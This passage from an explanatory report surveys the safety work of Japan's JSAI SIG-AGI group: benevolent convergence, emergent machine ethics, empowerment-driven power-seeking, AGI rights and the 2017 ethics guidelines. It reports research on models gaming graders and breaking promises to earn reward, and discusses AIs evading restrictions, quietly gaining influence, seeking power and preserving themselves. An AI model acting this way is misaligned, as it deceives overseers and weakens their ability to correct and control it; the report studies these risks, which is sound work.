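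The argument gives a reason to try, since even a small chance of a very large benefit can justify effort, but it gives no evidence that trying will work. Step 2 is also too strong, because even if benevolent convergence were impossible, people could still benefit from delaying superintelligence, declining to build it or keeping weaker systems under control. Yamakawa mostly set these options aside on the premise, stated in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, that stopping AI development would be difficult. The case for preparing for a loss of control therefore depends heavily on this political judgement.

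Yamakawa still proposed safeguards for the meantime. The 2025 plan combines alignment and monitoring with diplomacy to keep society stable, and a new organisation to act as a point of contact with advanced AIs. Yamakawa argued that very tight restrictions could give an AI a reason to evade them, while loose ones could let dangerous systems multiply. A few basic prohibitions, such as one on large-scale harm, would stay fixed. At the group's JSAI meeting in March 2024, Yoshinori Okajima and Yamakawa had also proposed putting a separate device inside each AI-equipped system to monitor it and step in when needed. In the December 2025 paper based on three to five historical cases, Yamakawa argued that trying to control AI can make it harder to control.

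### Testing the hypothesis

The best-known philosophical challenge to benevolent convergence is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, which would mean that intelligence alone does not guarantee kindness.

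Armstrong's claim does not refute Yamakawa's hypothesis, because it is about which agents are possible, while the hypothesis is about which agents might develop under certain conditions. But given the orthogonality thesis, the hypothesis depends on those conditions, which Yamakawa has not specified in enough detail to test. Instrumental convergence also gives a general reason to expect an AI to seek survival, whatever its goal, while Yamakawa has no equally general reason to expect benevolence.

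Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether current models act on what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

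They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided increasingly with graders over users or developers. Their choices between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

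A model's good behaviour can therefore depend on what it predicts will earn a high score. This makes kind behaviour under observation weaker evidence that an AI would stay kind after people lost control. The finding covers only one training method and one line of models, though, and a superintelligence reflecting on its values might develop differently. The finding also supports part of Yamakawa's case. Højmark and colleagues warned that training against bad behaviour may teach a model more about its grader without changing its preferences, which is a reason to doubt that conventional alignment will be enough.

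Yamakawa largely concedes the doubts about convergence. The essay on the NAIA vision states that the hypothesis is "not proven" and treats it as one scenario among several. Yamakawa has also suggested that an AI might choose to protect people because nobody can predict everything that will happen. A sufficiently intelligent AI might therefore preserve many forms of life as insurance, much as biological diversity helps life survive. Yamakawa told the SIG-AGI panel that it was still unclear how far an AI would take this reasoning. An AI that followed it could still preserve diversity by keeping just a few people, in poor conditions, so the argument supports humanity's survival better than its welfare.

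### Emergent machine ethics

Yamakawa has more recently tried to turn this hope into a research programme. In *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, Yamakawa and Hayashi proposed "superintelligence ethics induction" to make an AI beyond human control more likely to form altruistic values. Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues (2025) then brought the subject to the group under a new name in *Toward Emergent Machine Ethics*, at its 30th meeting in August 2025.

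Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest version that December in *Emergent Machine Ethics*. They argued that human supervision cannot keep up with AI, that fixed values cannot adapt as human values change, and that nobody can reliably control what emerges when many advanced AIs interact. They therefore want to study how people and AIs could develop ethical norms together, starting from values that people supply.

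One part of the programme uses game theory to look for conditions under which cooperation lasts. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents using another strategy cannot spread through the population. If E(S, T) is the payoff from playing S against T, then S is stable when, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). A cooperative ethic would be stable if exploiters did worse than cooperators in a population where almost everyone cooperates.

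Researchers can model this, but stability among AIs would not necessarily protect people. If people could neither help nor harm the AIs, excluding people might not change the AIs' payoffs. Yamakawa and colleagues acknowledged that ethics could settle into an uncooperative equilibrium and that a large imbalance of power might rule out real cooperation.

They also want AIs, people and hybrid systems to evaluate one another's ethics. That would spread supervision across many evaluators, but a model that seeks a grader's approval could learn to seek theirs too. If people cannot judge a superintelligence well enough to control it, they will also struggle to tell whether the ethics it develops are good.

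At the August 2025 panel, Naoto Iwahashi of Okayama Prefectural University made a related objection. Iwahashi thought it very risky for AI to create its own motives and wanted people to design them, including a motive to prevent human catastrophe. Yamakawa replied that such motives might arise naturally through instrumental convergence. This reply is weak because instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to avoid its own destruction, which is different from avoiding humanity's.

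Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University told the panel about a more practical approach. Endo assesses the moral development of language models using theories of adult psychology and dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal medicine to save his dying wife. Endo hoped that having models reflect on repeated dilemmas would move them to a stage that values diversity, but they had not yet reached it.

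A reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which promotes the same goal of living with AI, objected that equal coexistence would first require solving alignment or control. Another commenter answered that the manifesto implied more spending on both, and that coexistence need not be equal. The second point is hard to reconcile with Yamakawa's other work, because Yamakawa argued in 2024 for treating superintelligence as a holder of rights and maintaining relations with it on equal terms.

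### Could curiosity lead an AI to seek power?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025), the group's most mathematical work on safety, reaches a less comforting conclusion about AI that explores freely. Koichi Takahashi, of RIKEN and Keio University, and Yusuke Hayashi, of the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese AI safety organisation, summarised the paper for the group in JSAI's *The 29th SIG-AGI* (2025).

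Universal AI is a theoretical agent that would do as well as possible across all environments a computer could simulate. The standard version, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, chooses the action a that maximises

Σ w(ν) × Q(ν, a)

Here ν is a possible environment, w(ν) is the probability the agent assigns to that environment given everything it has observed, and Q(ν, a) is the highest future reward the agent could expect there after taking action a. The sum is over all environments. No real computer could carry out this calculation. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces the search through all possible futures with predictions of the agent's own behaviour, which it improves through experience.

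Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what it later senses. It is the largest possible mutual information between the two:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about what the agent will sense, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows its action. Suppose an agent in one room has four actions, each with a different outcome. If it picks each equally often, H(S) is 2 bits and H(S | A) is 0, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In another room all four actions have the same outcome, and its empowerment is 0. It would also be 0 if the four outcomes occurred at random whatever the agent did, because empowerment measures the agent's control over outcomes and does not increase with variety alone.

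An agent can rarely calculate this exactly, so it uses an estimate, called variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi showed that, for Self-AIXI, the estimate can take the form

E = I − D

where I is true empowerment and D is the gap between the best policy and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, measured so that it is never negative. To get this result, they equated the probability of certain actions given their outcome with the probability that the best policy would choose them. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and E rises to I.

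This proves less than the paper's title suggests. If D starts at 0.5 bits, the estimate rises from 1.5 bits to 2 in the four-outcome room and from −0.5 to 0 in the one-outcome room. Learning makes the estimate accurate in both rooms, but it gives the agent no reason to move from one to the other.

For that, Hayashi and Takahashi used active inference, a theory in which agents act to minimise a quantity called free energy. In their version, free energy is approximately prediction error minus variational empowerment. An agent that minimises it would try to predict the world well and keep many controllable options open. Given two regions with the same immediate reward, it would choose the one where it had more control.

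Earlier researchers had mostly explained power-seeking as a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argued that curiosity could be enough to cause it. An AI scientist that wanted only to discover the truth might gather equipment, money and authority because they would let it run more kinds of experiments. An audience member at the August 2025 panel raised the extreme case of an AI that, without any ill will, used all the sun's energy to investigate the universe.

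The convergence result assumes that the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start, that its candidate policies include the best one, and that it has unlimited computing power, memory and time to learn. The paper contains no experiments, and it argues but does not prove that empowerment leads to seeking power over people. An agent might instead find plenty of controllable outcomes inside its own laboratory. Still, the argument is a problem for Yamakawa's exploration route to altruism, because an AI could start accumulating power long before it settles on good values.

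In a paper for the group's December 2025 meeting, published by JSAI, Inoue Misaki argued that an AI could gain influence without openly seizing resources by taking over trusted occupations, such as teaching or curation. Inoue proposed ranking jobs by how easily AI could enter them and how much social influence they carry, then limiting AI's share of the riskiest ones.

### Should AGI have rights?

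Yoshinori Okamoto, the patent-law practitioner who proposed certifying AGI, has argued since at least 2023 that alignment should include rights for AI. In a paper in JSAI's proceedings that August, Okamoto described one type of AGI as having three parts: a model of the world, a problem-solving engine and an evaluation function that judges results. Okamoto proposed giving such a system the right to stop evaluating, stop solving problems, and remain in a state where it does not distinguish itself from other things.

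Okamoto argues that AI rights would mainly benefit the AI, but could also help people and superintelligence live together. In a March 2024 paper, Okamoto presents a theorem as a warning against alignment through optimisation. A second theorem, in a paper that JSAI published in December 2024, concerns the need for AI rights. Both proofs depend on certain assumptions, and a critic who rejects those need not accept the conclusions.

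Perhaps the strongest objection is that nobody knows who would hold the rights. Takehiro Ohya of Keio University, writing in a journal of Japan's communications ministry, asked whether a networked AGI contains "individuals" at all. Ohya also distinguished between granting personhood because of what a being is and granting it because doing so has good results. Doubts about whether AI can feel anything mainly weaken the first justification, but the difficulty of identifying individuals affects both. For example, if a company runs a thousand copies of a model and then merges their memories, it is unclear how many lives, if any, it has ended.

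Okamoto's certification scheme partly addresses this. One certificate would cover an AI's compliance with social norms and another its welfare, and certification would help establish which AIs hold rights. But certifying a model does not settle how to count its copies. Okamoto would also give certified AIs the right to stop illegal acts by uncertified ones. This could be dangerous if a certified model had learned to behave well only for its examiners. Earlier, in August 2024, Okamoto and Yamakawa suggested in JSAI's *The 27th SIG-AGI* (2024) that a country's voters could certify the data on social norms used to align AI.

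### Can an AI be wrong by its own standards?

Masaharu Mizumoto, a philosopher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, approaches alignment through the possibility of error. In the December 2025 JSAI paper, Mizumoto distinguished two kinds of error by their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if someone believes a shop is open when it is closed, the belief is wrong. With an intention, the world is supposed to fit what the person intends, so if someone means to buy butter and picks up margarine, the mistake is in the action.

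Mizumoto linked errors of belief to intentionality, the capacity of a thought to be about something, and so to "strong AI", the idea that a machine could really have a mind. Errors of action were linked instead to what the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of what it is intentionally doing. Mizumoto connected practical knowledge with having a body and a self, and expected it to become essential to alignment. For example, if an AI deletes the wrong file, an outside grader can mark the action as bad, but an AI with practical knowledge could recognise that it had failed to do what it meant to do.

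The main difficulty is that an agent can have practical knowledge and terrible intentions. A competent poisoner who picks up the wrong bottle has also made a mistake in action, and correcting it makes matters worse. Mizumoto's distinction may help explain what it takes for an AI to have aims of its own, which would be useful to anyone trying to align it, but it does not supply the right aims.

### How much of the group's work is about safety?

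About a third of the group's recent papers and talks have been about safety. At the 27th, 28th, 29th, 31st and 32nd meetings, 12 of 37 were mainly about alignment, loss of control, or rights and certification for AGI. The count excludes the 30th meeting, whose special theme was emergent machine ethics. Including it would probably raise the share. Yamakawa or Okamoto wrote or co-wrote 8 of the 12, so the group's safety work depends heavily on two people.

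None of the 12 reports an experiment in its title or abstract. The latest, from the March 2026 SIG-AGI programme, are Okamoto's talk on certification and Roy Siegelmann's invited talk on balancing social norms against truth in language models. Siegelmann discussed training and evaluation methods and warned that models aligned too closely with prevailing opinion could spread misinformation.

A broader definition of safety would add two papers that report tests, bringing the total to 14 of 37. Daiki Shirafuji and colleagues reduced social bias in three language models by training a copy of each on biased text and subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original. Hideyoshi Nishiyama and colleagues studied how people misread AI output and found that experience with a similar case on a simpler model helped correct these misreadings.

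## How much influence has the group had in Japan and abroad?

SIG-AGI's clearest influence has been inside JSAI, where its founders put AGI on the annual conference programme before the group officially existed. There is much less evidence that it has influenced Japanese policy or alignment research abroad, and some of that evidence is only that the same people are involved in both SIG-AGI and that work.

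### AGI at JSAI's annual conference

JSAI's members can propose and run themed "organised sessions" at the conference. In 2014, one of these opened with a survey by three of the group's future officers. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014), in *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence*, described four obstacles to building AGI:

- **The frame problem:** a system choosing an action may take impractically long to find the few facts that matter.
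- **Symbol grounding:** a system's symbols need to get their meaning from the real world.
- **Language:** people's categories are fuzzy, and most sentences can be read in more than one way.
- **Imagination:** a system has to handle situations that are not in front of it, such as the past or another person's point of view.

Arakawa and colleagues called the combination of deep learning with reinforcement learning one of the hottest areas in the field, which was a good judgment for early 2014. They were less accurate about language, suspecting that resolving ambiguity might require real understanding and that research with robots would be important for it. Language models have since become good at resolving ambiguity by learning mainly from text. They were cautious about timing, noting that experts had been predicting AGI within a few decades for several decades. They recommended listing the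 abilities an AGI needs and checking which ones existing methods could provide.

The survey ended by inviting readers to join the international AGI conferences and the reading circle that later became SIG-AGI. Ichisugi presented a paper on whole brain architecture in the same session, and JSAI's journal was due to print three related articles that year, including a translation of an American roadmap to human-level AGI. The future officers were already bringing foreign work on AGI to JSAI's members.

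The first part of the 2015 session was mainly about models of the hippocampus, and the second was mainly about social and ethical questions. The second part probably opened with *Artificial Intelligence and Future Society*, in which Ema described five British and American projects on humanity's future and argued that Japan needed a similar discussion involving social scientists and the humanities. By 2017, social and ethical questions had become the main theme. JSAI's call for papers for that year's conference advertised a session run by the group itself, "AGI and Its Effects on Society".

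In 2025 Yamakawa organised a session with Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, Akira Taniguchi, who had worked on the hippocampus models, and Kazuki Miyazawa of Osaka University. According to JSAI's *OS-12* (2025), the session's second part lasted 100 minutes, enough for five 20-minute talks. JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.40 No.6* (2025) lists a short piece by Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi, "Toward Hopeful Futures: AGI Safety and Alignment", apparently in a series of reports on conference sessions.

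AGI has also appeared in the conference's general sessions. JSAI's *Fundamental AI, theory algorithm* (2026) lists six papers for one such session in June 2026. Rzepka, the group's lead secretary, co-wrote one with researchers from the National Maritime Research Institute and elsewhere, on an AGI architecture modelled on the brain's two hemispheres. The other five were on subjects such as vehicle routing and brain imaging.

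These sessions show that the group's officers kept AGI on the programme for more than a decade. It is harder to show that they changed other members' views. The 2025 conference had at least 42 organised sessions, and by then language models would have made AGI a topic at JSAI even without the group.

### The 2017 Ethical Guidelines

JSAI's ethics committee was discussing the singularity seven months before JSAI recognised SIG-AGI, so the group did not introduce this concern to JSAI. JSAI had set up the committee in 2014, after a public backlash over a journal cover that showed a cleaning robot as a woman. Ema had lobbied for the committee. According to its minutes for February 2015, some members saw no prospect of a machine that could truly redesign itself, at least in the next ten years. Others thought the real threat was a superintelligence that nobody could understand or control, whether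 or not it had designed itself. Both sides agreed that a singularity was possible within a century.

In 2016 the committee drafted a code of ethics. Its slides from that June list nine members, including Matsuo, Ema, a science fiction writer and a science journalist, but none of the group's officers. The committee feared that, with AI booming, people outside the field would hastily publish something like "three laws of AI". At a public debate the same month, Shun Tutiya, of the National Institution for Academic Degrees and Quality Enhancement of Higher Education, told the committee to remove overlaps and not to declare things that researchers could not do.

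Matsuo (2017), the committee's chair, explained that the committee then revised the draft using comments from the public, ethics specialists and JSAI's editorial committee. JSAI's board rejected the text once before approving it, and JSAI published it in February 2017.

*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) addresses its first eight articles to JSAI's members. Members should contribute to humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, be fair, keep AI safe and controllable, and be honest about its limits. They should also check the effects of their work, warn society of any danger, protect whistleblowers, keep learning, and keep talking with the public. Article 9 requires AI to follow the same rules "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

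The English version of the guidelines sounds stricter than the original. In the English preamble, members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", while in the Japanese they only try to use them as a guide. The Japanese version of Article 9 also requires that an AI be *able* to comply, so it is more a test of ability than a command. Hideaki Takeda, a committee member, explained that "should" was changed to "strive to" during the board's discussions so that the guidelines would not impose obligations. Matsuo wrote that JSAI had no immediate plan to check papers or research projects against the guidelines.

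Tutiya's notes on the 2016 draft group its clauses by purpose and include nothing like Article 9, so the committee probably added the article during the revision. Matsuo compared it to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and wanted it to make people ask what being a member of society means. He thought characters such as Astro Boy and Doraemon had made it easy for people in Japan to imagine an AI as a member of society. In JSAI's *Open Discussion* (2017), Ema classed the guidelines as mostly research ethics, except for Article 9, which concerned AI that itself behaves morally.

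### Criticism of Article 9, and the group's part in the guidelines

Danit Gal, from an ethics initiative of the engineering association IEEE, criticised Article 9 at a public discussion in May 2017. According to JSAI's *Detailed Report on the 2017 Public Discussion* (2017), Gal called it a possible double standard. Gal said that people expect a machine to act as morally and responsibly as a person, but machines cannot yet bear responsibility, and people supply their data and algorithms. Gal argued that AI would also need duties and responsibilities if it was to be a member of society, and that the guidelines did not seem to have considered this.

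Three of the drafters replied. Koichi Hori said that Article 9 dealt only with what should follow if someone built an AI that could become a member. The committee was not claiming that AI was equal, superior or inferior to people, which he said was for society to decide. Toyoaki Nishida argued on more practical grounds that it could help to give AI some social or legal standing, as companies have, because AI was beginning to make decisions about people's lives and property, while law and custom had developed for dealing with people. The novelist Satoshi Hase thought that an AI unable to explain itself could hardly become a member.

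Hori and Hase largely answer Gal by making the ability to take responsibility a condition of membership. But it is still awkward to give AI rules written for human researchers. Article 8, for example, asks members to keep improving their own abilities. An AI that followed this literally would keep making itself more capable, which could make it harder to keep the AI under control, a requirement of Article 5.

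Yamakawa spoke on the panel that day, though not as a drafter. He said that generality alone was little cause for special alarm, because its effects would grow gradually out of those of existing AI. He was more worried about autonomy, because an AI that learns from reward can come to treat means as ends, as a child comes to value money, and so acquire goals its designers did not choose. He suggested kill switches and ways to detect dangerous subgoals, and said that preventing such goals from forming led back to the problem in Article 9 of giving AI ethics similar to people's. He already thought that stopping AI development was almost impossible, a premise of his later work on living with AI.

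These remarks came three months after publication, so they could not have shaped the text. Yamakawa could plausibly have contributed at the drafting stage, since he became JSAI's editor-in-chief in 2016 and the editorial committee commented on the draft that year, but Matsuo credits the committee only as a whole. The guidelines came from people who knew the group well, though not from the group itself. Matsuo had co-founded the whole brain architecture study group, and Ema had spoken at SIG-AGI's first ordinary meeting.

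The ethics committee's work reached the government. The Cabinet Office posted Matsuo and Nishida's article *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2016) on its website. The article introduced readers to foreign organisations concerned with advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI. The posting shows that officials had access to the article, but not that it changed a policy.

### Speakers and ties abroad

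The group's connection with the AGI Society goes back to Yamakawa's paper at the 2012 Oxford conference, on how the hippocampus might inspire an answer to the frame problem. After Goertzel's founding talk in 2015, participants discussed working together on open AGI research with groups such as WBAI and OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project. Those discussions show shared interests but are not evidence of a joint project. Pei Wang, who helped start the AGI conferences, gave the group an invited talk in 2023.

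Other speakers came from outside that circle. In February 2021 Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, spoke for an hour on risk analysis and took half an hour of questions from Hiroshi Nakagawa and Kurihara. In the abstract published by JSAI SIG-AGI (2021), Baum defined risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. AGI could itself be a very severe risk but could also help with many others, so an analyst has to consider both. Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI brought a 2% chance of catastrophe but cut the chance of other, equally severe catastrophes from 5% to 1%. Building it would reduce the total risk from 5% to about 3%. If it cut the other risks only to 4%, the total would rise to about 6%. Nobody can yet estimate these numbers well, but Baum argued that risk analysis can be useful even without them.

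José Hernández-Orallo, of the Technical University of Valencia, spoke that November on measuring how general an AI is. In the abstract published by JSAI SIG-AGI (2021), he proposed measuring abilities instead of scores on particular tasks. An evaluator would work out what makes problems of a given kind harder, then find how difficult a problem the system can solve. This could reveal a large difference between two systems that both score 70%, if one solves all the easy problems and the other fails at random. Doing this for many abilities would give a profile of a system's generality.

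The talk was directly relevant to SIG-AGI because the group's definition of AGI is vague. It may have influenced individual researchers, but the group still described AGI in nearly the same words in March 2026.

The group could still attract speakers with industry experience in March 2026. Its guest at that month's meeting, Roy Siegelmann, had worked in Amazon's AGI and Alexa divisions. He spoke over Zoom about language model alignment.

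More ideas seem to have come in through these ties than gone out. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Yamakawa in 2017, and *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* drew some debate from readers in English. This attention falls well short of alignment researchers elsewhere building on the group's papers. Hayashi and Takahashi's work on empowerment may be the most likely to be taken up, because it is in English and addresses a question that researchers abroad already study. Many of the group's other papers are working papers in Japanese, so foreign researchers have less reason to look for them.

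### Newer safety organisations and the AI law

The AI Alignment Network (AIアライメントネットワーク) shares some people with the group. Hayashi belongs to the network and has written papers with both Yamakawa and Takahashi. The network is also active at JSAI independently of the group's officers. According to JSAI's *OS-32* (2025), the network's Ryota Takatsuki organised a session at that year's conference with researchers from the University of Tokyo, the National Institute of Informatics and the company CyberAgent. The network and the group belong to the same small community, but shared authors do not show that one influenced the other.

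The Japan AI Safety Institute (AIセーフティ・インスティテュート) came about differently, when the government set it up in February 2024. In May 2025 parliament passed a law to promote the development and use of AI. The institute has its own links with JSAI. JSAI's *OS-42* (2025) names Akiko Murakami of the institute as one of nine organisers of another session that May. None of the nine was an officer of SIG-AGI. Murakami also co-wrote a talk there with researchers from universities, companies and a government agency.

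The release of ChatGPT and the international diplomacy that followed probably explain both the institute and the law without any help from the group, though its years of open meetings on AGI may have made Japanese officials more ready to take AGI's risks seriously.

### Does Japan need a "sovereign AGI"?

In the JSAI-published abstract of a December 2025 paper for the group, Tomohiro Inoue argued that AGI and general-purpose robots would make explosive economic growth possible, but that limited resources, limited demand and reliance on imported AGI could hold it back. Inoue expected critics to reply that Japan could grow just as fast with foreign AGI and should not spend huge public sums on a model with little chance of winning. Inoue answered that countries importing AGI could stagnate or decline, so Japan must have a "sovereign AGI" of its own.

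Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who directs the University of Tokyo's AI Center, made a partly similar case in a lecture on 13 November 2026. Moriyama (2026), in *Can "Humanity" and "Morality" Dwell in AI?*, reported that Kuniyoshi wanted Japan to keep developing its own foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built, because it might otherwise lose access to the technology. But he saw little chance of Japan beating the United States and China using the same approach, given their lead in data and computing power. He wanted Japan to develop its own strengths early, in how robots use their bodies, how they develop mentally as children do, and how humanlike their character is.

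Kuniyoshi also runs the robotics part of Moonshot, a government research programme, though he gave the lecture in a personal capacity. The programme aims to have robots that learn and act by themselves living alongside people by 2050. Its second phase, from 2026 to 2030, focuses on general-purpose humanoid robots. Kuniyoshi described a future in which these robots outnumber people by more than two to one and work in factories, on farms and in disaster zones as the population shrinks. He cited an estimate that the world market for humanoids could reach $8.7 trillion by 2050.

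Inoue and Kuniyoshi both want Japan to have its own AI, but they disagree about how much that would achieve. Much depends on who would profit from AGI. If most of the money went to the model's owner, a Japanese robot maker running foreign AGI would keep little of it, and Inoue's worry would be justified. If good robots remained scarce while several countries sold capable models cheaply, Kuniyoshi's plan would be the better use of public money. Inoue's plan also has to overcome the obstacle Kuniyoshi pointed out, because a sovereign AGI far behind its rivals might not prevent stagnation either.

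Moonshot's robotics programme began in 2020, and its first phase ended in November 2025, just before Inoue's paper came out. The paper was almost certainly too late to affect the decision to concentrate on general-purpose robots, so the similarity between the two is not evidence that the group influenced national strategy.
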